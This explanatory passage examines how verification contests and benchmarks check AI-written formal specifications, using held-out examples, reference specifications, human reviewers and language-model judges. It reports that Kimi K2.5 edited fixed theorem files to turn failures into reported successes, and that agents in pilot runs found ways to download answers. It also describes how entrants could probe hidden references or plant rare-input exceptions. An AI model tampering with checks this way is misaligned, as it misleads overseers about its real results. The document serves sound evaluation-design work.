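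Xie and colleagues also conclude from the Verus proof that the reference accepts every correct program. This follows if the program is correct and each input has only one right answer. If an input has several, the proof shows only that the reference accepts the answers this program gives. For example, if a task asks for any position of a value and the reference demands the first, a program that returns the first position will pass both the website's tests and the proof. An entrant whose program returns the last position would still lose, even though that answer is also correct. Expert review has to catch such mistakes.

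Writing references takes a lot of expert time, but organisers do it once per task rather than once per entry. CLEVER's 161 references took an average of 40 minutes each, or about 107 hours in total, not counting proofs. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng et al., 2026) avoids this work by using a formal "equivalence score" that needs no reference. However, without an independent statement of the task, a formal check can't detect when a program and a specification agree on the wrong behaviour.

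### VeriBench's estimate of equivalence

CLEVER can require an equivalence proof because it fixes the types of the inputs and outputs. In *VeriBench*, agents translate Python programs into Lean and choose their own types and theorems. If one agent's program sorts integers and another's sorts natural numbers, for example, a theorem about one can't simply be applied to the other. *VeriBench* tried running the reference tests and theorems on the agents' programs, but abandoned this because such mismatches made correct work fail.

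Instead, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's theorem statements with the reference ones and rates their equivalence from 0 to 10. It does this three times, and the score is the median rating divided by 10. Codex scored 0.102 on average and Claude Code 0.098, although every file they produced was valid Lean. The highest average was 0.156, for a Gemini model on a somewhat different set of tasks.

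A few harsh ratings can't fully explain scores this low, but the agents didn't necessarily misunderstand 90% of the programs. People chose which properties to include in each reference, and an agent that sees only the Python code may prove useful properties that the reference omits. Also, only about 57% of the reference theorems have complete proofs, so some of the others may be false.

There is little evidence on how accurate the judge is. A different model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rated theorem statements that five people had also rated. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.61, and the rank correlation was about 0.38. The researchers don't claim that this result carries over to the Sonnet judge, and they acknowledge that Sonnet might favour Claude Code, which ran on the same model. The judge's estimate can help find files whose theorems omit the main property, but it is too uncertain to decide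 a close contest.

### A second model in place of an expert

An independently written formalisation might stand in for a reference. Maji tested how often two models agree when they separately formalise rules from 96 clinical-trial documents, such as limits on age or body mass index. One model, the Specifier, extracts the numerical conditions and writes them as a Dafny predicate. Another, the Implementer, extracts them separately and writes a program that decides whether a patient is eligible. The Implementer receives the names and types of the predicate's variables, but not the limits. Dafny then checks whether the program and the predicate give the same answer for every patient.

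Maji excluded documents for which a model produced unusable output. For the rest, the results were:

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | Incompatible conditions | Missing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

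The newer models in the last row agreed less often than two copies of GPT-4.1-mini. This doesn't show that they were less accurate, because there were no human answers to compare with, and two copies of one model may share mistakes. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the models. The Specifier was always told to read literally and the Implementer to infer what the trial's designers meant, so some disagreement was to be expected. The models also had only one attempt, so they couldn't correct a program after Dafny rejected it.

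Agreement fell quickly as documents became more complicated. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, agreement was 78.6% for documents with one to three conditions and 15.4% for those with eight or more.

The one program that passed by calling the Specifier's predicate came from GPT-4.1-nano. It included a comment that the model had found no numerical limits in the text, and it called the predicate on the next line. Maji found the program by searching every agreeing program for the predicate's name, and removing it reduced the agreement rate for that pair from 14.3% to 13.2%. Such a search would miss a program that got the same result indirectly.

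Another pair agreed on conditions that no patient could meet. Their agreement gave no sign of the problem, which was found by a test with deliberately altered conditions. A second model is cheap enough to help choose which entries a person should read, but it isn't reliable enough to replace the reference. With these agreement rates, many correct entries would probably fail.

### Keeping the reference hidden

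An entrant can learn what is in a hidden reference by submitting different specifications and comparing the results. Suppose the description of the sorting task leaves open whether to keep repeated values. An entrant can submit one specification that keeps them and another that drops them, and see which one passes. If there are k such choices with two options each, and the organisers report only pass or fail, there are 2ᵏ combinations to try, or 32 for five choices.

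More detailed feedback would help honest entrants most, but it would also let an entrant reconstruct the reference much faster. Suppose the organisers report separately whether the entry implies the reference and whether the reference implies the entry. The entrant can submit a specification with a single clause, such as "the output contains no repeated values". It is far too weak to score, but the entrant learns from the second result whether the reference requires that clause. Settling five such choices takes only five submissions.

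Organisers can limit scored submissions, delay the results until the contest closes, or give detailed feedback only on practice tasks. If entrants have to write the equivalence proof, they see the reference after they commit, so each task can be used only once. Organisers could publish a cryptographic hash of the reference at the start, which is a short fingerprint of the file that doesn't reveal its contents. Entrants could then confirm afterwards that the reference hadn't changed. Sosso and colleagues published hashes instead of their agents' specifications and proofs, so that future models couldn't learn CLEVER's answers from them.

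An agent may also find the reference file. *VeriBench* runs each task in a fresh container without the reference, and the organisers block websites that hold copies, after pilot runs revealed ways to download the answers. During the proof, the agent needs to read the reference but mustn't be able to change it. Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model in the CLEVER experiments, often edited parts of the file that were supposed to stay fixed. It sometimes added an assumption to the theorem or rewrote a specification. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes until the researchers began restoring the original text automatically.

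A published benchmark can't keep its references hidden from models trained later. CLEVER's references have been public since 2025, so a new model might reproduce one from memory. The agents in the 2026 experiments don't seem to have relied much on memory, since they disagreed with about half of the references. But once the developers publish corrected versions, a model that has memorized them will match them more often without understanding the tasks any better. A contest with prizes would therefore need unpublished references.

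## Can held-out examples of behaviour expose a wrong specification?

An expert has to write a hidden reference specification, and comparing an entry with it requires a proof. Organisers can avoid both by testing the entrant's specification on examples that the entrant hasn't seen. They only need to know the right verdict for each example. This works well for catching ordinary mistakes, such as a forgotten clause, provided the examples include wrong answers as well as right ones. It works much less well for catching an exception that an entrant has hidden on purpose.

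### Four kinds of example

A specification doesn't compute an answer, so organisers test whether its precondition accepts the right inputs and its postcondition the right outputs. Suppose the sorting task covers lists of at most five integers. Here is one example of each kind, with a faulty specification that it catches:

| Example | Right verdict | Faulty specification it catches |
|---|---|---|
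| Valid input: [3, 1, 3] | Accept | Precondition "no repeated values" |
| Invalid input: [6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1] | Reject | Precondition "any list" |
| Right output: [1, 3, 3] for [3, 1, 3] | Accept | Postcondition "strictly increasing, a rearrangement of the input" |
| Wrong output: [] for [3, 1, 3] | Reject | Postcondition "ordered" |

Valid inputs catch specifications that exclude the hard cases, and wrong outputs catch specifications that require too little, so these examples stop trivial entries. Invalid inputs and right outputs catch specifications that require too much. Permitting longer lists is harmless in a sorting task, but in other tasks an extra input can make a correct program impossible to verify. For instance, binary search doesn't work on unordered lists, so nobody can verify a binary search program if the precondition permits them.

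Held-out examples come from the task, not from the entrant's program, so they also catch the specification "the output is the empty list", which can pass mutation testing but rejects the correct output [1, 3].

### Running a specification

A verifier analyses a specification without running it, so organisers who want to run one must first turn it into a program. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Verus by extending a feature that translates specifications into ordinary Rust code. A condition that begins "for every position in the list" becomes a loop over the positions. For the sorting task, "ordered" becomes a loop that compares items, and "a rearrangement of the input" can become a check that each value appears the same number of times in both lists.

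Each "for every" and "there exists" needs a lower and an upper limit, because the loop that checks it has to end. One natural way to specify sorting, "every value occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input", breaks this rule because it covers all integers. Even with 64-bit integers, the loop would run about 18 quintillion times. The entrant has to restrict the condition to values that occur in either list, or compare the counts directly.

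The version that pairs up equal values in the input and output is no better. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, and the Verus feature can't search them because it loops only over whole numbers and characters.

For each example, the evaluator first tries to prove with Verus that the specification accepts or rejects it, and runs the translated code only if neither proof succeeds. For the two highest-scoring models, running the code settled a large share of the verdicts on postconditions. The researchers dropped the usual proof that the Rust code matches the specification, because that proof can fail even when the code is good enough for a test.

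### Examples from a programming contest

Agarwal and colleagues took their examples from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Each of their 581 tasks gives an AI agent a problem in plain language and asks it for a precondition and a postcondition. Codeforces has official tests for every problem, but these contain only valid inputs and right outputs. Most of the examples to reject come from *hacks*. Once a competitor's program has passed the official tests, rivals can submit an input that they expect to break it, and there are three possible results:

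- The input violates the problem's rules, so it becomes an invalid input in the benchmark.
- The input is valid and the program gets it wrong, so the program's answer becomes a wrong output.
- The input is valid and the program gets it right, so the answer becomes another right output.

Codeforces's own software makes these judgements, so the researchers didn't have to label the examples themselves. An AI agent wrote the code that converts each example for Verus, and the researchers kept an example only if converting it back reproduced the original text exactly. The average task has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs.

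The agents had up to 75 minutes and $2.50 per task. They could run Verus and saw three examples that an adequate specification accepts. To pass, a specification had to correctly accept or reject every example, including the hidden ones.

| Model | Right on every example | Right on every example it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
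| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 21.5% | 24.8% |

Some failures don't come from misunderstanding the problem. Many of the open models' specifications didn't compile, nor did 54 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 245 failed specifications. Some tasks may also be impossible to pass in this format, although at least one model succeeded on at least 86% of the tasks.

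Chance also affected which tasks a model passed. GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the whole benchmark three times and passed 56% to 58% of the tasks each time, but not always the same ones. It passed 75.6% of the tasks at least once and only 34.8% all three times, so a single attempt was a poor guide to whether the model could specify a particular task.

These results date from about May 2026, and nobody seems to have published any for later models. Proof scores on some benchmarks rose sharply between May and October, so current systems may well write better specifications than the models in this table did.

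### What the hacks caught

The postcondition "true" passes every official test, because none of them contains anything a specification should reject. Most of the difference between the table's two columns therefore comes from the hacks. About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted every valid case also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output, compared with about one in eighteen for Gemini.

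One task is to split a range of whole numbers into pairs so that no pair has a common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification only ruled out pairs of two even numbers. For the range 3 to 6, it accepted a hacked program's answer of (4, 5) and (3, 6), even though 3 divides both 3 and 6. Another task is to choose four sticks that form the best rectangle by a given formula. The same model wrote a function for comparing rectangles but never used it in the postcondition, so the specification accepted any rectangle that the sticks could form.

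Invalid inputs exposed a different mistake. One task is to find a point that lies in all but one of several rectangles, and its description states that such a point exists. Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex both left this condition out of the precondition. With the correct postcondition, the omission makes the specification infeasible, because no such point exists for three rectangles that don't overlap.

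Random wrong answers are much less likely to expose a subtle fault. For example, if the numbers from 1 to 20 are paired at random, the rule that no pair may contain two even numbers is satisfied only when every even number is paired with an odd one. That happens in 10! of the 654,729,075 possible pairings, or about 0.55%. The faulty specification therefore rejects more than 99% of random wrong answers, and 100 of them would expose it at most 43% of the time. A competitor's program that has passed the official tests no longer makes crude mistakes. Its remaining wrong answers are close to right, and a nearly correct specification tends to accept them.

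### How many examples are enough?

Suppose a specification wrongly accepts a fraction q of the wrong examples that organisers might draw. The chance that n independent draws expose it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The formula gives these chances:

| Wrong examples accepted (q) | 12 draws | 55 draws | 100 draws | 300 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 11% | 42% | 63% | 95% |
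| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

If a specification accepts a fraction q of wrong outputs, about 3/q randomly drawn wrong outputs give a 95% chance of exposing the fault. A missing clause often makes q large. For example, a sorting specification that requires only ordered output accepts any wrong output that is in order. If half of the wrong outputs are in order, seven random examples expose the fault more than 99% of the time. A fault that affects one wrong output in a thousand takes about 3,000 examples for a 95% chance. Choosing examples adversarially raises q, and raising it from 1% to 10% helps about as much as drawing ten times as many examples.

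Agarwal and colleagues calculated how their scores would have changed with fewer examples. If a task has T examples of one kind, the specification handles P of them correctly, and organisers keep k at random, they find a fault with probability

1 − C(P, k) / C(T, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, if only one of 55 wrong outputs reveals the fault and the organisers keep 25, they find it 25/55 of the time, or 45%. The models' scores fell steeply over the first few examples and had almost levelled off by 25 to 50 of each kind. Right outputs took longest, with some models still failing new ones at 50 to 75.

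This shows that the later examples mostly expose the same faults as the earlier ones. It can't show that few faults remain, because the calculation includes only faults that the full set exposed. Hacks also aren't independent, because competitors copy each other's ideas, and fifty hacks that exploit the same weakness may reveal little more than one.

If some labels are wrong, adding examples also makes a correct specification more likely to fail at least one. For instance, if one label in a thousand is wrong, a correct specification would fail at least one of 300 examples about 26% of the time. Organisers who require entries to pass every example should check any example that many otherwise good entries fail.

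### When a test gives no verdict

Verina has far fewer examples per task than Verus-SpecGym, with medians of 5 to accept and 12 to reject, but Ye and colleagues chose them carefully. They made at least three wrong versions of most of the examples to accept. In the task of deleting the item at position k, the right output for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2 is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The wrong outputs are:

- [1, 2, 4], which has the wrong length;
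- [2, 2, 4, 5], which changes an item before the deleted one;
- [1, 2, 4, 4], which changes an item after it.

Each of the three examples violates exactly one of the reference postcondition's three clauses, so a specification that leaves out any clause accepts the example that violates that clause. These examples are better at catching a missing clause than dozens of random lists, because most random lists would violate all three.

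Verina's evaluator tests an entry by comparing it with the reference specification at the values in each example. Lean can often work out the answer automatically. If a "for every" or "there exists" remains, the evaluator generates values for it and looks for a counterexample. It also tests the opposite claim and keeps the more definite of the two results.

Sometimes neither attempt settles the question, and the evaluator returns "unknown". Ye and colleagues then report a range, counting every unknown as a failure for the lower end and as a success for the upper end.

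A benchmark can report a range, but a contest has to decide who gets the points. If "unknown" counts as a success, entrants have a reason to write specifications that are too complicated to run. If it counts as a failure, a correct specification can lose because it describes sorting by pairing positions. Agarwal and colleagues count only definite right verdicts, but they give agents the checking tool and the sample examples, so an agent can check whether its specification runs before submitting it. That seems the fairer rule for a contest.

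For preconditions, the two benchmarks use "sound" in opposite senses, so anyone comparing their detailed results has to swap the labels.

### Rewarding specifications for what they reject

Wrong outputs can also help train models to write specifications. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models existing Dafny programs and rewarded them for adding specifications. Rewarding them only for passing verification would teach them little, since the postcondition "true" passes for any program that terminates.

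To make the wrong outputs, the researchers had a language model propose about five inputs for each program and ran the program on them. The model then suggested about three wrong values for each output, aimed at likely gaps in a specification. For a program that returns the largest item of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong values include 14 (the sum), 100 (an arbitrary large number) and 3 (an item that isn't the largest). Another model then looked for weaknesses that the examples had missed, and the researchers added examples to cover them. This produced 58,256 wrong outputs for 5,002 programs at a cost of about $250.

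A specification scores 0.5 if it compiles and verifies, plus 0.5 times the share of wrong outputs it rejects. Suppose the wrong outputs for a sorting program given [3, 1, 3] are [], [1, 3], [0, 0, 0] and [3, 3, 1]. "Ordered" rejects only [3, 3, 1] and scores 0.625. "Ordered, same length" rejects all but [0, 0, 0] and scores 0.875. "Ordered, a rearrangement of the input" rejects all four and scores 1. If the precondition excludes an input, the specification counts as accepting every wrong output for it, so excluding repeated values doesn't raise the score. A submission scores 0 if its postcondition is "true", its precondition is "false", it contains an unproved assumption or it changes the program.

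Huang and colleagues report that training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's verification rate from 11.2% to 16.8%, and the rate at which its specifications rejected wrong outputs from 21.4% to 27.0%. These are relative gains of 50% and 26%, measured on 232 long programs from contest problems with eight attempts each. Better specifications probably also helped with verification, because Dafny checks each part of a program using only the specifications of the parts it calls. The trained model's specifications still accepted nearly three quarters of the wrong outputs.

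A comparison with training on reference specifications is more encouraging. One program searches a list for a name and returns whether it found it. The reference postcondition requires the name to be in the list if the program returns "found". It requires nothing when the program returns "not found", so it rejects only two of the eight wrong outputs. A model rewarded for matching or exceeding this reference added a condition about the first item and rejected five. This already exceeded the reference, so a stronger condition would not have earned more reward. The model rewarded for rejecting wrong outputs wrote the full condition, that the program returns "found" if and only if the name is anywhere in the list, and rejected all eight.

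The researchers also trained a smaller model without the reward for passing verification. It wrote specifications that rejected more wrong outputs than the normally trained model's did (29.4% against 22.2% on a single attempt), but fewer of its specifications verified than before any training. A contest that tested only wrong outputs would have the same problem, because a specification can reject every wrong output by rejecting all outputs. In the sorting task, "the output has length −1" does this.

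### Shared blind spots and deliberate exceptions

SpecRL treats an output as wrong only because the program doesn't produce it. If a sorting program drops repeated values, the correct answer [1, 3, 3] could be among the examples to reject. Huang and colleagues want specifications that describe existing code, including its bugs, but a contest needs examples labelled according to the task's requirements.

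Organisers who write the examples can make the same mistake as the entrant. If an organiser never thinks of repeated values, no example will contain one, and a specification that requires "strictly increasing" output will pass every test. Hacks reduce this risk because many people write them, each looking for something that somebody else overlooked. But the hackers were attacking programs that had already passed the official tests, so their examples may contain few crude wrong answers. A specification that accepts "a correctly sorted list, or the empty list" could reject every near miss in a large collection, and the entrant could then submit a program that always returns the empty list. Organisers can catch that entry by running its program on the held-out inputs too.

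A more careful entrant could confine the fault to rare inputs. Suppose the specification requires correct sorting except for lists of exactly 1,000 items, and the program returns zeros for those lists. The proof succeeds, and both the specification and the program pass every test unless an example has exactly 1,000 items. The coverage formula doesn't help, because the entrant chooses q and can make it as small as they like. Relying on held-out examples therefore brings back some of the guesswork about which inputs matter, which the proof was supposed to remove.

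These tests also can't check some correct specifications, because those specifications can't run. Huang and colleagues lost 17% of the candidates for their largest set of programs at this step. Most of the 1,146 failures came from missing definitions, and only 20 came from quantifiers without usable limits. They could have used Dafny to prove each verdict instead, but on ten sample programs that took eight times as long on average.

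### Is a short specification easier to test than a long program?

One reply to this objection is that organisers now have to test only a few lines of specification, because the proof covers the program, however long it is. This is mostly right for a task like sorting. A program might sort every list correctly except those with 1,000 items, and a tester would find the fault only by trying that length. A specification written in good faith is more likely to fail by omitting a whole clause. If it omits "a rearrangement of the input", a tester can expose the fault with almost any input, because the specification will accept as output a list of zeros of the same length. An exception for 1,000 items is also much easier to see in a three-line specification than in a program of several hundred lines.

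Specifications in current benchmarks are closer in length to programs than the reply suggests. In Verina, the median specification has 4 lines and the median program has 9, but the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program has 38. Specifications can also be as complicated as programs. In one Codeforces task, the program must count the points with whole-number coordinates covered by a set of circles. Gemini's postcondition sorted and merged intervals to compute the count, and it rejected the right answer even when all the circles coincided. Opus 4.6 passed with a simpler description that considered one column of points at a time.

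A short text isn't necessarily easier to get right, either. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified wrongly and that had only one right output for each input. For 153 of them, the same model wrote a Python program that passed the tests. Asking for a program instead of a specification would have avoided the mistake in those tasks.

The reply is therefore strongest when the specification describes a correct output without computing it. When a postcondition contains its own algorithm, it needs the same testing as a program, and the proof shows only that two programs agree.

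## Can people or language models judge whether a specification is right?

Automatic checks compare a specification with something else, such as a trusted program, a reference specification or a set of labelled examples, and somebody has to decide whether that other thing is right. Only people know what they wanted the program to do, so human review can find faults that every automatic check misses. But in experiments people often approved specifications that were too weak, and a language model acting as judge missed about a quarter of the faults that tests had caught. Approval from either is therefore weak evidence. An objection can be much stronger evidence, because a reviewer can back it with a wrong output and a machine can confirm that the specification accepts it.

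### Why reading a specification should be easier than reading a program

A specification doesn't have to be efficient, so its author can write it in the most natural way. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen say that nobody should need to read a circuit's equations again. A circuit for large numbers has to split them into pieces and keep each piece within a range, and people easily lose track of the ranges. In their scheme, people read the specification and leave the range-checking to a language model and the proof checker.

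The same applies to sorting. A fast sorting program might switch between several methods depending on the length of the list, but a reviewer can ignore that and read just two conditions, that the output is ordered and that it is a rearrangement of the input.

This is a good argument for reading the specification instead of the program. It doesn't show that people read specifications well.

### How well people read them

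Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023, *STL*) tested 62 adults, most with little or no background in formal methods. Each participant saw a capture-the-flag game on a small grid and rules for the blue team's movements. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on how things change over time. Participants had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a losing plan (too weak), or allowed no plan at all (infeasible).

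They got 45% of their 30 cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so always answering that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50%.

Participants were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win but usually wrong when the rules permitted a loss, and the second case accounted for most of the errors. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer could easily do the same with the specification "ordered, same length". The reviewer sees that it accepts [1, 3, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 3] and approves it, without noticing that it also accepts [0, 0, 0].

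Notation made no detectable difference to participants' scores. They saw some rules as formulas, some in English and some as decision trees, and they preferred the English but did no better with it. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (the correlation with score was 0.28), but the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The length of the rules had no clear effect either, but all of them were short. Siu told MIT News that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

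Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to break the habit of stopping at the first good example. They had 55 people judge ten specifications each in a similar game. Two groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software also checked whether each path obeyed the rules. The group with the software scored 67%, the group without it scored 66%, and a control group that drew nothing scored 62%. The differences were not statistically significant, but with so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 45%, because participants chose between two answers instead of three.

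Trained readers do better but still make mistakes. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students and researchers on linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Participants described formulas in English and wrote formulas from English descriptions. Two members of the team got the idea for the study at a research talk, where the speaker's introduction to the logic contained an error that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) repeated the study with five more groups, some of which also answered questions about a variant of the logic. The table shows the share of wrong answers, with the groups from the first study at the top.

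| Group | Describing formulas | Writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students on a later run of the course | 24% | 47% |
| 22 students on a course about autonomous agents | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course a year later | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents from a specialist symposium | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students new to the logic, before a lecture | 48% | 66% |
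| 24 students on the same course, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

The questions varied between groups, so small differences mean little. But every group made fewer mistakes when reading than when writing, which somewhat supports having a second person read what the first wrote. Training also seems to help, since students who had taken a relevant course did much better than beginners.

### From temporal logic to program contracts

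Some of these mistakes can't occur in an ordinary precondition or postcondition. Four of the researchers read "if red is on, then red is on three steps later" as a rule for every moment, but the formula applies only at the first moment. A sorting postcondition relates one input to one output, so the question of when it applies doesn't arise.

Some participants wrote "both x and y" where they needed "if x then y", and the same mistake spoiled 15 of CLEVER's reference specifications. Some evidence also comes from studies of Z, an older notation that, much like a contract, relates the state before an operation to the state after it. Siu and colleagues summarise a study in which students on a specification course recognised 89% of the symbols correctly but correctly interpreted only 79% of the logical implications and 63% of the incomplete operations. In another study they cite, computer scientists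 trained in Z fell back on habits from everyday language, and years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training.

Unlike contest reviewers, none of these participants had a verifier to experiment with, and most of those in the two game studies weren't specialists. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate of how accurate contest reviewers would be. The participants' tendency to approve specifications probably applies to contest reviewers better than the 45% does, because the human annotators whose labels DafnyCert contradicted also erred almost entirely by rating specifications too highly.

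### What a careful review found in SP1

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. It imitates a processor that follows RISC-V, an open standard for machine instructions. In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify 62 instructions against the official RISC-V specification. Gunton (2026) reviewed that claim for the Ethereum Foundation in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*.

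Gunton first listed everything the proofs assume without proof, including four axioms, such as one stating that a memory-protection feature is off, and every assumption attached to an individual theorem. Gunton then restated a typical theorem in words. For the ADD instruction, it is roughly "if SP1's equations accept this step, then SP1 and the reference processor end up in the same state". The review also covered SP1's own results on the official RISC-V tests.

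One of those tests exposed a bug in an instruction called JALR, which adds two numbers and jumps to the resulting address. The standard requires the processor to set the last bit of the sum to zero before jumping, but SP1 skipped that step. The Lean theorem for JALR was still valid because it assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four, which excludes every input for which the missing step matters. An entrant who restricts a sorting task to lists without repeated values can likewise avoid inputs that the program handles wrongly, although SP1's assumption was stated openly and marked in a comment as unproved. The practical risk was small because compilers almost never produce such inputs, and SP1 crashed on them instead of proving something false. Succinct has since fixed the bug.

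Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list each remaining theorem with its goal and assumptions, and judge whether they were reasonable for RISC-V. The agent found a theorem that was vacuous because, through a copying error, its assumptions required the same value to be both 0 and 1. It also found theorems about loading two or four bytes from memory whose specifications described loading one byte.

By Gunton's count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs. The other 11 were:

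- three with no theorem;
- six with unfinished proofs, four of which also had the wrong specification;
- one with a vacuous theorem;
- JALR, whose theorem excluded valid inputs.

A tool such as comparator would have flagged the six unfinished proofs. It would have accepted the vacuous theorem and the JALR theorem, because both had complete proofs of what they stated. The instruction behind the vacuous theorem turned out to be correct, and proving this was easy once somebody had corrected the typing error.

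### Reading "checked in Lean"

Mathematicians face the same problem when somebody announces that Lean has checked a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) is a guide to such claims from a project run by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. It poses four questions, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists as:

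1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Software can do most of the checking for the last three questions, given enough computing power. (Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.) The first question needs a reader who understands both versions of the statement.

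Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any mathematician who knows Lean would notice this. A statement that depends on a long chain of definitions is much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

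That reasoning works for a famous theorem, because a mistake in a definition would probably make the statement false and impossible to prove. It fails in a contest where entrants write their own specifications, since a mistake that weakens a specification makes the proof easier.

The Riemann hypothesis is at the other extreme. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Xataka reports that the statement fits on one line and was already in Lean's standard mathematical library, so Alpöge didn't write it. The work of checking a statement depends on how many definitions it needs and whether somebody other than the entrant wrote them, not on the length of the proof.

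Readers also need to check which theorem the code is about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but someone who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

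### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It published a written paper and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the intermediate steps in the Lean version don't follow the written proof, so the Lean version can't confirm that the written proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code proves its final theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

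In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. For a term involving pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

A small experiment shows how such differences can arise. The researchers gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

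How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If the final theorem is correct, the weaker lemma was evidently strong enough to prove it. Likewise, a contest reviewer who wants to know whether a program is right can ignore the lemmas inside its proof and read only the final specification and its definitions. But someone who wants to reuse the paper's lemma elsewhere can't rely on the Lean code to support it. In a translation task such as VeriBench's, the intermediate theorems may also be part of what the entrant has to get right.

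Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This rules out a method that works for every text, but it gives little evidence about whether a competent reader can check a three-line specification.

Mathematicians are also debating whether the final theorem answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. In the same article, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, responds to doubts about the software by pointing out that the proof passed checkers that people had built themselves. That is good evidence that the logic is sound, but every checker uses the same formal statement, so adding more can't settle what the statement should have been.

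### Language models as judges

A language model can read thousands of specifications that nobody has time to review. Agarwal and colleagues compared a language model's judgments with their Codeforces tests, and the model missed 26% of the failures the tests caught.

This figure covers only faults that the tests could find. The judge may also have detected faults that the tests missed, and the figure doesn't show how often it rejected good specifications. Still, a judge that misses a quarter of known faults is too unreliable to decide who scores, especially if entrants can try again. If each faulty specification had an independent 26% chance of getting past the judge, an entrant who submitted five would have a 78% chance of getting at least one through.

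Models look more useful for finding suspicious places. Hicks's agent found real faults in the SP1 proofs, and GPT-6 Astra found the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes lemma in under four minutes. But both had hints from people. The agent had the JALR bug as an example of what to look for, and Bastounis and colleagues had told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them. Neither case shows how many faults a model would miss without help, or how many false alarms a person would have to check.

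### Translating a specification back into plain language

Organisers could also ask a model to translate an entrant's specification into plain language without showing it the task. A person could then compare the translation with the original description without having to read formal notation.

An accurate plain-language translation of a specification can still hide its fault. In linear temporal logic, "red until green" requires green to come on eventually. Greenman and colleagues worried that people would translate the formula as "red is on until green is on", which doesn't show whether they know that green must come on. The CLEVER specification for removing repeated values, which accepts the empty list, would probably also sound right in plain language.

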